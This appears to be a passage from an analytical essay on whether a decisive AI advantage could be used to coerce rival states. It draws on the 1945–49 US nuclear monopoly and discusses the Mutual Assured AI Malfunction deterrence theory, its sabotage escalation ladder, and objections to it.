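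More hopefully, they argue that a promise of restraint does not have to be perfect. Rivals would be uncertain whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain one, and whether it would use one against them. In the example, lowering the rival's estimate of the danger from 50% to 30% would be enough to prevent a war, though the rival would still consider the danger serious. The promise would also only have to last until the rival caught up. A short-lived advantage is therefore harder to use as a threat, but it makes a promise of restraint easier to believe.

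### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to Dialogue Review, one option people discussed at the time was to build up the arsenal, threaten a first strike and carry it out if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that even Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

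The United States did not strike, and it gained little from being able to. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none had the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city with food and coal by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade nearly 11 months later.

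Rivals had certainly seen what the atomic bomb could do, and revealing it had not made it ineffective, since no country could reliably stop a bomber carrying one. The main problem was that the American monopoly was probably not decisive. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, with few aircraft and crews ready to deliver them. Its planners could not count on so few bombs to keep the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States might have built bombs and trained crews faster if it had meant to exploit its lead, so these numbers understate what was possible.

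It also misjudged how long the lead would last. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the following month. A government waiting for the right moment to use its advantage would have lost it about four years earlier than expected.

The third obstacle was moral and political. *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that killing millions of people without a claim of self-defence would have been unacceptable, and that what counts as a decisive advantage therefore depends on the owner's values. Stalin may have reasoned similarly when he blockaded Berlin. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over access to one city was not very believable, even from a country that had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

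AI might weaken this last obstacle. If a state could disable a rival's missiles with software, or with small warheads that killed tens of thousands, its leaders would find it easier to justify an attack, which would also make their threats more believable. The restraint of 1945–49 is therefore only partly reassuring.

Later crises are less relevant. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines four, from Cuba in 1962 to the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999, and argues that nuclear superiority does not help a state coerce its rivals. That fits most of the evidence on nuclear threats, but the weaker side in those crises usually still had some nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. A decisive AI capability would matter because it would remove that protection.

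### Threatening the AI project instead

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project. Because every state knows this, none should try. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states benefit from holding the means of sabotage in reserve, and AI is the target.

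The sabotage could become more severe in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training data, chips or model.
3. Hackers openly attack its cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens other targets, and the conflict widens.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, because large data centres are easy to find and nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

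A state may struggle to know when to act, because a rival's breakthrough in AI may not be visible from outside. If it waits for proof, it may act too late, since copies of the finished model could be anywhere, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that espionage and inspections will prevent such mistakes. However, inspectors still can't reliably tell what a rival's chips are doing, and a state that wanted to hide a project would not cooperate with them.

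Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the threat works only if states believe AI could be decisive. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 1% chance of losing 1,000 would not accept a loss of 400 to avoid it. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do so, although it knew what a bomb could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that sabotage could escalate into war and that the standoff would probably be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades. They want states to use the time to agree on ways of checking each other's projects, and to improve their cyberattacks so that they can sabotage projects without bombing them.

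But relying on cyberattacks brings back the problem that Green and Long describe. Such attacks would often depend on flaws unknown to the victim, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Telling a rival about the flaw would let it protect itself. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, worked because Iran did not know it was there, so it could not have deterred Iran beforehand. A state could reveal an old attack to show its skill, but its rival might hope that better security would stop the next one.

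A missile remains a threat after everyone has seen it, so threatening to bomb an AI project may be the most convincing way to deter it. Bombing is also the step most likely to start a war. If the same data centre runs hospital systems, banks and military logistics, the owner would lose those services too, so a country that uses AI more has more to fear from an attack on its data centres.
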